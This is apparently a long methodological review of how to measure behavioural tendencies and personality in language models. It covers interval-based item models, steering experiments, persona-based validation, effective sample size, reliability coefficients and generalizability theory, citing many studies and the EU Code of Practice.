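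For the interval [−2, 4] with a = 1, half the width, r, is 3, so a′ = e^(1/3), or about 1.40, and the divisor σ(a′r)² is about 0.97. For a test taker at θ = −4, the rising factor is σ(1.40 × −2), or about 0.058, and the falling factor is practically 1. Dividing their product by 0.97 gives a success probability of about 0.06. At θ = −2, the rising factor is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.52. The probability reaches 1 at the midpoint, θ = 1, then falls symmetrically to about 0.52 at θ = 4 and 0.06 at θ = 6.

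Capabilities can be treated as a special case of tendencies where too much can never do harm. Then b_u goes to infinity, the falling factor becomes 1, and the model reduces to the two-parameter logistic model with difficulty b_l.

An interval also expresses a difference that a single number would miss. Colour preference has no bearing on a question about the capital of France, so that question's interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A choice between two nearly equal pots requires having almost no colour preference, so its interval is close to [0, 0]. Both intervals are centred on zero, so their midpoints would not distinguish the two questions.

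To estimate θ, researchers need the interval for each item and a record of which items the model got right. They then look for the value of θ that makes this record most probable, by maximizing

ℓ(θ) = Σ [y log P(θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(θ))]

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the sum runs over all items. A model that succeeds on items with the interval [−3, 1] and fails those with [0, 3] probably has a θ below 0. In a simulation with a true θ of −1.5 and 1,000 random intervals, this method returned −1.514, while a simpler averaging method returned −1.09. The simulated answers followed the bilogistic model by design, so the result confirms that the estimation works when the model is true. It is no evidence that language models follow it.

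### Steering twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. For each tendency, they made about 350 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a lack of ability should rarely cause a mistake. In one, a researcher must choose between a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 and a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to assign this question the interval [−1, +3]. A strong taste for risk leads to the gamble, but even the highest level of risk aversion on the scale doesn't prevent the right choice, the guaranteed $500.

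Twelve models answered the questions under seven system prompts, graded from −3 to +3, and once more with no system prompt. The +3 prompt for risk aversion describes an "absolute and unconditional preference for certainty". If the method works, the estimated θ should rise with the level of the prompt. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Eight of the 11 exceptions were for extraversion, where Nemotron's correlation was only 0.12.

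These correlations show that the method can detect a bias that researchers induced. They reveal less about the tendencies models have without such prompts, because the prompts nearly dictate the answers. For example, the +2 prompt for risk aversion tells the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one has a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. Where the estimates didn't follow the prompts, the reason is unclear. Llama 3.2, a small 3-billion-parameter model, still scored as prudent when told to be overconfident, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can't tell whether it resisted the instruction or was unable to follow it.

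The estimates without a system prompt are closer to natural tendencies, and they differ considerably between models. Some are fragile. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion with no system prompt, which is extreme risk-seeking, but +1.33 with a prompt that told it to have no systematic preference. GPT-4o and o1 both had a default estimate of −1.34, but the measure of fit was slightly below zero for each, so θ explained essentially none of the variation in their answers. In another case, the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393. A standard error that large usually means that all sufficiently low values of θ fit the answers equally well.

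### Predicting success on new questions

A latent variable should help with prediction, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right. The baseline classifier used each question's 18 demand levels from ADeLe, and a second version also used the question's annotations for tendencies. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

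One test used 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the accompanying text, so a model prone to answering beyond what it knows (ultracrepidarianism) would do badly. Adding the annotations for this tendency raised the average AUROC by a little under 0.02, from just under 0.7.

A harder test used six existing benchmarks designed without tendencies in mind, including law-school and civil-service examinations. It involved a different set of twelve models from the steering experiment and only three of the tendencies, since preference for red has no natural counterpart in such questions. When the classifiers had to predict results on a benchmark absent from their training data, the tendencies raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068) and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only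 0.0015 and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.38). A classifier trained on other questions from a benchmark may already have learned from them whatever the annotations would add.

A gain of 0.019 is small but useful, particularly because unseen benchmarks are what matter in practice. It supports latent tendencies less strongly than it may appear to, because the classifiers received the intervals of the questions and never a model's θ. The result shows that knowing which tendencies a question penalizes helps prediction, but not that a θ measured on one set of questions predicts behaviour on another. The paper's abstract makes this second claim, and attributing a tendency to a model requires it to be true. Researchers could test it directly by estimating each model's θ on the purpose-made questions, putting it into the bilogistic formula and comparing the predictions with results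 on a new benchmark. The twelve models also come from only four families and answered the same questions, so they are not twelve independent confirmations.

The same data support the use of intervals, because an interval's width seems to carry some information that its midpoint does not. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced each interval with its midpoint, AUROC on unseen benchmarks fell by 0.007 to 0.008. The drop was statistically significant under two of the three methods they tried for rounding the midpoint.

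### A battery of 28 tendencies

Four tendencies, one of them a preference for red, are too few to profile a model. In October 2026 Romero and colleagues, whose team included several members of the earlier one, released materials for 28 tendencies. These include risk aversion and impatience, needs such as the need for power, the Big Five, social tendencies such as cooperativeness and Machiavellianism, and ten human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work. Some of them are closely related. Romero and colleagues treat the need for power and the value placed on power as separate constructs because psychologists do so for people, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the distinction holds for AI.

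GPT-4o wrote 8,376 questions from the rubrics, each with a correct option, a biased option and a distractor that is wrong for some other reason. It stored an interval with each question, such as [−2, +3] for a question meant to detect agents below −2. Every interval starts at −3 or ends at +3, so a single question can detect too much of a tendency or too little, but not both. Researchers need both kinds of question to locate a model on the scale.

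As a check, GPT-5.1 read each finished question with its rubric and assigned an interval without seeing the stored one. It matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. The exact-match rate ranged from 59.7% for the interval [−2, +3] to 7.7% for [0, +3], because GPT-5.1 tended to extend short intervals and trim long ones. The rate was 62.1% for cooperativeness and 6.2% for psychopathy, but the question sets differ too much in size to rank the constructs.

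None of this is evidence about any model's tendencies, because no model took the test. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 worked as question writer and rater, and the comparison measures whether they applied the same rubric in the same way. If the rubric for psychopathy actually described bluntness, the two could still agree on every question. Romero and colleagues state that the check does not estimate any system's θ and that there is no ground truth for the intervals.

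The check is still useful as quality control because every estimate of θ depends on the intervals. If a rater places them all one level too high, the estimates will also be about one level too high. Over the whole battery, the differences nearly cancelled out, and the centres of the intervals shifted by only 0.05 of a level on average. For universalism, however, GPT-5.1 came within one level on only 54.4% of the questions, so a universalism score would depend heavily on which set of intervals a researcher used.

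### Propensities in the EU Code of Practice

Regulation also now addresses behavioural tendencies. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, who can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, among others. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

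The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Its list of ten includes misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, hallucination, lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Signatories treat all of these as possible sources of systemic risk. They also commit to reporting a model's propensities, and how planned versions may differ, to the EU's AI Office before release, and to monitoring the model afterwards.

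The commitments to measurement are looser. Signatories must run state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances are things like access to tools. The "and/or" means that they need not measure every propensity on the list. They must use capabilities to define the risk tiers that determine whether a model is acceptable, and may also use propensities.

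The evaluations that providers do run must meet a standard that has much in common with psychometrics. Results must be reproducible, internally valid (free of methodological flaws) and externally valid (a usable proxy for behaviour outside the test). This is close to what attributing a tendency involves. But a provider may demonstrate external validity by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world, which is much easier than predicting behaviour in real use and checking the predictions.

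The rules on elicitation suit tendencies less well than capabilities. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or further training to bring out the full range of what a model can do, so that an evaluation doesn't underestimate it. For a capability such as designing a weapon, the upper end of that range matters most. For a tendency, both the range and the typical behaviour matter. In the steering experiment, system prompts moved the risk aversion of Llama 3.3 from −2.13 to 2.22, while its score without any prompt was 0.78. The range is relevant to somebody worried about misuse, while the default score is relevant to an ordinary user. Signatories' evaluations must also match the expected conditions of use, which brings the results closer to typical behaviour, but the code does not specify which of these figures a description of the model's propensities should contain.

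## What counts as the test taker

Most psychometric statistics describe differences between test takers. A correlation between caution scores and cautious behaviour, for example, shows whether test takers who score higher also act more cautiously. Computing it requires more than one test taker, and their scores must differ. A lack of variation caused a smaller problem in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). One model gave the same answer to two items in all 1,250 versions of the prompt, and the researchers had to drop both items before they could calculate how well the rest agreed.

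Psychologists get variation by testing many people. With language models, the researcher has to decide what takes the place of the people, and that choice determines what a study can conclude. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each run draws a different member.

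### Runs, personas and models

The simplest option is to give one model the same questionnaire many times. The answers then differ only because the software samples tokens at random. Repeated runs let the researcher estimate how precisely they know the model's average answer to that prompt, but they are a poor basis for correlations. If each item goes into a fresh conversation, a randomly high answer to one item doesn't make a high answer to the next more likely. Sühr and colleagues also found too little variation between repeated runs for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

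Researchers can also give one model many personas. A model told to be a shy librarian and then a boastful salesman will give very different answers, and researchers can check whether the differences form a sensible pattern. This can show how coherently the model portrays people.

To learn how models differ from each other, researchers have to test many models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete a word is, five times each. They split every rating into parts:

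rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what the models' ratings have in common, and the "model" part is a model's general tendency to rate high or low. The "model × word" part is how a model's rating of a particular word departs from those two patterns. Researchers can separate it from noise by repeating the ratings. This part accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's departures on one scale also helped predict its departures on the others.

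This is good evidence that the ten models differ in consistent ways, at least with the prompts that Kriegmair and Wulff used. But the 75 million ratings cover only those ten models, and they don't show whether the differences predict behaviour outside the rating task.

A questionnaire that predicts behavior across personas may not predict it across models. Suppose that models A and B both play characters well, so that friendly characters rate themselves as agreeable and write warm emails, while hostile ones do neither. Across personas, the questionnaire predicts the emails almost perfectly. Without a persona, however, A might rate itself 4.5 for agreeableness and write curt emails, while B rates itself 3.5 and writes warm ones, so someone who chose the model with the higher score would get the less friendly one.

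### 18 models and 1,250 simulated respondents

Serapio-García and colleagues conducted the most thorough persona-based study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 under a different title from the preprint. The preprint covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models, which had only been pre-trained, and 12 were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had also trained them to follow instructions.

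Serapio-García and colleagues prompted each model to answer to match a short biography, such as that of an animal-shelter worker who likes mushroom ravioli. They combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the rating scale, which gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items, one at a time. The items came from a 300-item personality questionnaire called the IPIP-NEO, the Big Five Inventory, and 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression and creativity.

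They first checked internal consistency, or how strongly responses to the items for one trait correlate, using Cronbach's alpha and two similar measures. They required at least 0.70 on each, where 1 is the maximum. The base model PaLM 62B (62 billion parameters) had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67 for the five traits. Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned version of the same size, had alphas between 0.84 and 0.96, and the 540-billion-parameter version had alphas between 0.95 and 0.98.

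They then compared the two personality questionnaires. Extraversion on one should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and less strongly with the other four traits. In the table below, "same trait" is the average correlation between matching traits. "Gap" is that average minus the average correlation between traits that don't match, and they wanted it to be at least 0.40.

| Model | Training | Same trait | Gap |
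|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |

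Training mattered most. All six base models had same-trait correlations near zero, whatever their size. Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better, and five of the 18 models reached the required gap. In the larger instruction-tuned models, personality scores tended to correlate with the 11 other scales as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents reported less aggression.

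In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues tried to shape the traits by adding adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent" to the prompt, with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", to request one of nine levels of a trait. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. Moving from the lowest level to the highest shifted Flan-PaLM 540B's median scores by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, but shifted Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78. All the models did worse when the prompt set all five traits at once.

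The shaping also affected what the models wrote. Four of them wrote social media updates with the same shaping instructions, and separate software estimated personality from the text. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.67 with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison is biased in the models' favor because an instruction to be extremely extraverted pushes both the questionnaire answers and the updates in the same direction, and the people received no such instruction. The prompts also covered each trait from one extreme to the other, and a wide range of scores tends to raise correlations. The experiment still shows that a questionnaire can be used to check whether a persona prompt will affect a model's writing as intended.

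### Portrayed people or default character

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) object that these results could depend on the personas chosen, and that it is unclear whether a language model should count as an individual or a population. They treat each of their 17 models as one individual. They leave out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because both need a proper sample of individuals, and nobody knows how to construct one from language models.

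The design would reward versatility whichever personas were chosen. A model that could play anybody would do very well, even if it had no character of its own. If a model's character were so firm that it ignored the biographies, it would give nearly the same answers for all 50, leaving little variation from which to calculate correlations. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind following instructions and understanding language also help models to emulate personality, which would explain why training and size mattered. On this reading, they measured how well a model can portray people, which is a capability rather than a behavioural tendency.

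They defend this by arguing that they need variation in scores to calculate how one test relates to another. They say a single score per model, or repeated sampling, would not allow that calculation, while fixed personas provide variation that others can reproduce. They also call the traits "synthetic" throughout. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, a news item from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that models can "reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user".

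This is a good defence of a claim about portrayal. But the preprint also concludes that the test responses "accurately capture latent LLM personality levels", which is easy to read as a claim about the models' own character. The data can't support that reading, because every prompt in the validation experiment included a biography. A study of default character would need to test many models without personas and show that their scores predict how they behave.

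### 750 rows from 25 models

Repeated runs can also make a study look much larger than it is. Suppose researchers give 25 models a caution questionnaire and a behavioural test 30 times each, as Contreras did with a questionnaire, and find that the two correlate at r = 0.30. Their sample size is still 25 models, even though their spreadsheet has 750 rows.

To calculate a 95% confidence interval, they convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is about 0.31. The standard error of z is 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of independent test takers. They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to correlations.

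- With N = 25, the standard error is 0.213 and the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.62.
- With N = 750, the standard error is 0.037 and the interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.36.

The first interval, which is the correct one for a claim about models, is compatible with a strong relationship or none at all. The second seems to establish a modest relationship. More runs would make each model's average more precise, but only more models would increase N. With 25 models, a correlation must be at least about 0.40 for the interval to exclude zero.

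Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the data. For an average over all rows, it is approximately

effective N = rows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per model and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between models rather than between runs of the same model. If ρ is 0.9, the 750 rows are worth about 28 independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 192. So the more consistently each model answers, the less another run adds.

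Even 25 may be too high if some of the models are closely related. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one leaderboard are built on very few pre-trained ones. A larger sample, such as the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues used, helps most when the models come from different families. It is also unclear what a representative sample would be, since nobody has defined the population of language models.

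The 1,250 simulated respondents have a similar problem, because they come from only 50 biographies. Some of these overlap heavily. Two describe the same pizza-loving Tom, and another two describe people with nearly identical ambitions, one of them a widow who wants to be a famous photographer. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that duplicating personas doesn't create enough random individual variation for factor analysis, and they report one only as an exploratory check. Their strongest correlations would remain strong even if only the 50 biographies counted as respondents. A correlation of 0.90 has a confidence interval of about 0.89 to 0.91 with 1,250 independent respondents, and about 0.83 to 0.94 with 50.

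### Copies that interact

Researchers also create many agents from one model and let them talk, for instance to simulate a community. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tests whether such agents can still count as separate test takers. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen3 model with the same system prompt and settings. The copies differed only in a private brief, which gave each copy one of two outlooks on how to divide a budget.

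In one condition the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in another they received the briefs but never talked. All the agents answered a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory before and after. Zheng and colleagues added up how far each agent's five trait scores had moved. With a community-grant budget, the total averaged 1.68 points for agents that talked and 0.76 for those that did not. With a budget for retraining workers, the figures were 1.63 and 0.71. Both differences, of about 0.9 points, were statistically significant but amount to only about 0.18 points per trait.

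Conversation with others explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. In a control condition, agents had the same briefs and wrote about as much text, but had no partners. Their scores moved by 1.45 and 1.43 points, roughly three quarters of the way from the silent agents' change to the talking agents' change. The difference between these agents and the talking ones was not statistically significant. Much of the change therefore seems to come from having a long history in the context, regardless of who wrote it.

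Scores can also drift without becoming dependent, as they could for eight agents that never interact. Agents that talk can influence one another, so a strange remark by one may affect all eight. The direct evidence of dependence is weaker than the evidence of drift, with intraclass correlations within runs ranging from −0.08 to 0.13. At the upper end, treating the agents as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 1.91, so eight agents would provide about as much information as four independent ones.

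Zheng and colleagues still have good reason to count each run as one observation, as they do in their main tests. Eight runs, each with eight agents that talk to each other, then give a sample of eight rather than 64. A researcher can't know in advance how far the agents will influence each other within a run, and repeating the whole simulation avoids having to guess.

### Weights, system prompt or harness

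Even a study of a single model has to specify what the model includes. The narrowest candidate is the weights, the parameters fixed by training, but they produce answers only in response to some text, so no score belongs to them alone. An empty system prompt is also a test condition. In the steering experiment by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, Llama 3.2 had a more extreme risk score with an empty system prompt than with one that asked for no preference.

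Researchers who want to know what training did to a model can still make claims about the weights if they test each model with a range of system prompts. They can then separate the variation between models from the variation between prompts, much as Kriegmair and Wulff did for models and words. If the models rank in roughly the same order with every prompt, the differences between them probably lie in the weights.

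For a company that runs a customer-service chatbot, the natural unit to test is the model with its system prompt, because this is what customers encounter. Changing the persona may affect more than tone, as Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) report in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* that shaping a model's personality alters its capabilities and safety.

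When a model works as an agent, the unit tested should also include the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Zheng and colleagues offer a hint of how much this can matter. They switched off the part of their software that turned conversations into structured memories, leaving the agents with verbatim excerpts. Agents that talked drifted more than agents that had neither briefs nor conversations, and switching off structured memory increased this difference from 0.49 to 1.71 points in one scenario and from 0.65 to 0.96 in the other. Neither result could reach statistical significance, because the test without structured memory had three runs per condition, so the results only justify further investigation.

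The choice of unit also determines when a score goes out of date. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. The old score then describes the earlier version, and only retesting can show whether the new one behaves the same way. An update halfway through a study is worse, because the resulting change can be mistaken for an experimental effect. In Zheng and colleagues' additional tests, the DeepSeek runs with conversation used a model labelled "deepseek-chat", while those without it used "deepseek-v4-flash", and nobody recorded the exact versions. Any difference between the two conditions could come from the conversation or from the model.

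*Personality testing of large language models* (2024) reports limited stability over time. For a hosted model, such a result could mean that the questionnaire is unreliable or that the provider has changed the model. Researchers can distinguish these explanations more easily if they use a dated version, as Serapio-García and colleagues did for the GPT models, or keep their own copy of a model with downloadable weights. Even with dated versions, Serapio-García and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI was running its models in a compressed form, with parameters stored less precisely to save memory.

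Updates also affect what a score is compared with. Ye and colleagues note that psychologists interpret a raw score by comparing it with a norm group, a representative sample of test takers. A caution score of 3.8 that is above average among one year's models may be below average among the next year's, even if the model hasn't changed. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues suggest that rapid progress may make it impossible to define a stable population of models, in which case researchers will need measurement methods that don't depend on one.

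## Reliability: whether a measurement repeats

A caution score tells us something about a model only if a second measurement would give roughly the same score. Classical test theory, the oldest framework for studying this, treats every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the measurement, and the error is the difference between one result and the true score. A true score can still be incorrect. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a perfectly reliable thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

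If errors are unrelated to true scores, their variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

A test's reliability depends on the group of test takers. Suppose a questionnaire measures caution in a varied group of models. The models' true scores have a variance of 0.09 and the errors have a variance of 0.03, so the reliability is 0.09/0.12, or 0.75. In a group of closely related models, the true scores might have a variance of only 0.01. With the same error variance, the questionnaire's reliability would then be 0.01/0.04, or 0.25.

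Low reliability also makes relationships between variables look weaker than they are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Even if the trait completely determined a behaviour and researchers measured that behaviour without error, the inventory's scores could not correlate with it at more than √0.40, or about 0.63.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a repetition. If researchers repeat only the random sampling of tokens, the true score is the model's average answer to one exact prompt, including any effect of its wording. If they also vary the wording, that effect counts as error. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different reliabilities without contradicting each other.

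### The reliability coefficients

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate reliability by comparing measurements that ought to agree.

| Type of reliability | Comparison in people | Comparison in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same test on two occasions | Repeated runs of one prompt, or runs months apart |
| Parallel forms | Two equivalent versions of a test | Paraphrases, reordered options, translations |
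| Split-half | Two halves of the items | Two halves of the items, or of a model's recorded runs |
| Internal consistency | All the items with one another | The same, across models or personas |
| Inter-rater | Different people scoring the same answers | Different human or model judges |

The usual figure for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. Meyer and colleagues give its standardised form for k items with an average correlation of r:

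alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 6.1/6.49, or about 0.94. Sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.20 also have an alpha of about 0.94, because alpha rises with the length of the test. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items have little in common.

Split-half reliability needs a correction, since the correlation between two halves describes a test half as long as the real one. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the whole test:

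reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.54, the corrected figure is 1.08/1.54, or about 0.70. A more general version, Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r), predicts the reliability of a test made K times as long. Doubling a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 should raise its reliability to 0.89, provided the new items are as good as the old ones.

By these measures, questionnaires for language models can be very reliable. Contreras found alphas from 0.930 to 0.974 for the five factors of the chatbot questionnaire, and split-half reliabilities from 0.927 to 0.995. Contreras chose the items using half of the runs, which could have inflated the figures, but they barely changed when recalculated from the other half. However, both halves came from the same 25 models and the same prompts.

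When judges sort answers into categories, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 90% of a model's replies cautious, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44 (0.08/0.18). Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rate open-ended answers about personality and obtained a weighted kappa of 0.86. This is strong agreement, but two judges would also agree if both gave higher ratings to long answers. Agreement may also depend on the judges' instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines differences in wording as slight as "You are an expert evaluator" versus "Act as a judge".

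### Repeated runs and temperature zero

When people retake a test, weeks may have passed and their mood or circumstances may have changed. Rerunning a prompt in a fresh conversation involves none of this. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) avoids the term "test-retest" for its repeated runs because only the random sampling of the answer differs between them.

In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each answered a survey 20 times as each of the same 30 simulated respondents. Reliability ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded a published human figure of 0.78, but only the people had time to change between sessions.

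*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) repeated 58 items after about eight months. New answers to an item correlated with the earlier ones at 0.56 on average. Duplicates of an item within one run correlated at 0.53, so time and any updates by providers added no detectable error.

Single answers are noisy, but averages of many answers can be reliable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three items twice with identical prompts. They gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.55. For 35 other items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the models' average answers correlated at 0.915.

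Researchers can remove most of the sampling noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but this doesn't show that a tendency is stable. Suppose a model rates the statement "I ask before deleting files" and gives a probability of 51% to the answer 4 and 49% to the answer 2. At temperature zero it answers 4 every time, and its retest reliability looks perfect. If a slight rewording reverses the two probabilities, it answers 2 every time. With sampling, the average answers would have been 3.02 and 2.98, so temperature zero makes a trivial effect of wording look like a difference of two points.

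Repeating a test under the same settings doesn't guarantee the same result. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists hardware rounding errors and unannounced model updates as remaining causes of variation. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), models completed a sorting task about values ten times at temperature zero. Qwen3-32B's results correlated perfectly across runs, while GPT-5.1's correlated at only 0.473. DeepSeek-V3 was less consistent at temperature zero (0.599) than at 0.7 (0.773).

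To reduce error, Truong and Koyejo recommend combining temperature zero with randomizing the prompt's format and averaging over the versions. This advice is sensible for a test with right answers. A test of a tendency should probably use the temperature users get, since how often a model does something is part of what the researcher wants to know.

### Wording, order and format

Early studies found that language models were sensitive to details most people would ignore. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that Huang and colleagues combined different instructions, item wordings, languages, option labels and orders into 2,500 configurations. *LLMs and Personalities* reports that shuffling the questions substantially changed personality scores, although larger models were mostly more consistent. Li and colleagues found that the order of the options hardly affected GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B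 but affected ChatGPT and the smaller Llama 3 8B more. Replacing a noun usually did little, while changing the logic of a sentence often made results inconsistent. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), earlier conversation also affected the values that models expressed while playing characters. After chats about different topics, the characters' rank order was less stable than people's in every model, even though the comparison favoured the models.

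Ye and colleagues report more reliable results for personality than for political opinions, and they cite one study that found consistent values across paraphrases and translations. But they also describe a common pattern in which paraphrased versions of a personality questionnaire agree poorly even though its Cronbach's alpha is above 0.8.

These findings are compatible because alpha compares items within one version of the test. For example, three models might rate every agreeableness item 5, 4 and 3 respectively, then 3, 4 and 5 after the instructions change. Alpha would be 1 for each version, since each model's ratings are the same across items, but the correlation between versions would be −1. Anything that affects all the items together, including a response bias, can keep alpha high.

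Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected over 2 million responses from 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters and found that personality scores were unstable even in large models. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that scores were consistent across five trials in neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt described a location or an event. The shifts were limited for models on their own and much larger for AutoGen, a framework for building agents, whose conscientiousness scores dropped sharply in several locations.

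The largest recent evidence concerns ability tests. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered eight benchmarks in ways that left the correct answers unchanged, such as adding typos or stray characters, or paraphrasing the text. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3% for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4% and 5.7%, respectively. These figures overstate the typical effect because they take the worst change in each group. The paraphrase figures are more relevant to questionnaires, which seldom contain typos.

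A single alteration changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that alterations account for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answers correctly. The true share may be lower, because they ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random sampling.

A change in rank may reflect only a small change in score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with several prompts. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some models still moved by as many as seven places in the ranking, because those in the middle had nearly equal scores. A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) separately counts answers that become wrong after rewording and those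 that become right, since equal numbers of each would leave the average unchanged.

Format can matter more than wording. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on safety questions with and without multiple-choice options. Measured safety was higher without the options, by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences reflect the whole procedure, not just the options.

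### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory has a single error term. A researcher who finds a reliability of 0.60 cannot tell from it whether to add items, wordings or judges. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972, splits the error by source. If every model does every task in every setting, researchers can split each score much as Kriegmair and Wulff split their word ratings:

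score = overall average + model + task + setting + interactions + remainder

A setting here could be a prompt wording or a harness. A hard task that lowers every model's score equally doesn't affect comparisons between models, but when the model × task interaction is large, the models' order depends on which task the researcher picked.

With V for variance, n_t tasks and n_s settings, the generalizability coefficient is

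G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n_t + V(model × setting)/n_s + V(remainder)/(n_t · n_s)]

Testing more tasks shrinks the second term in the brackets, and testing more settings shrinks the third. Repeating the same task in the same setting shrinks only the random part of the last term.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the consequences with simulated data in which language models mark 120 written requests by learners of English. The marks are meant to measure the requests, so differences between models count as error. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a median agreement of 0.93, but G was only 0.74 once prompts and models counted as sources of error. Running the same model and prompt five times raised G to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

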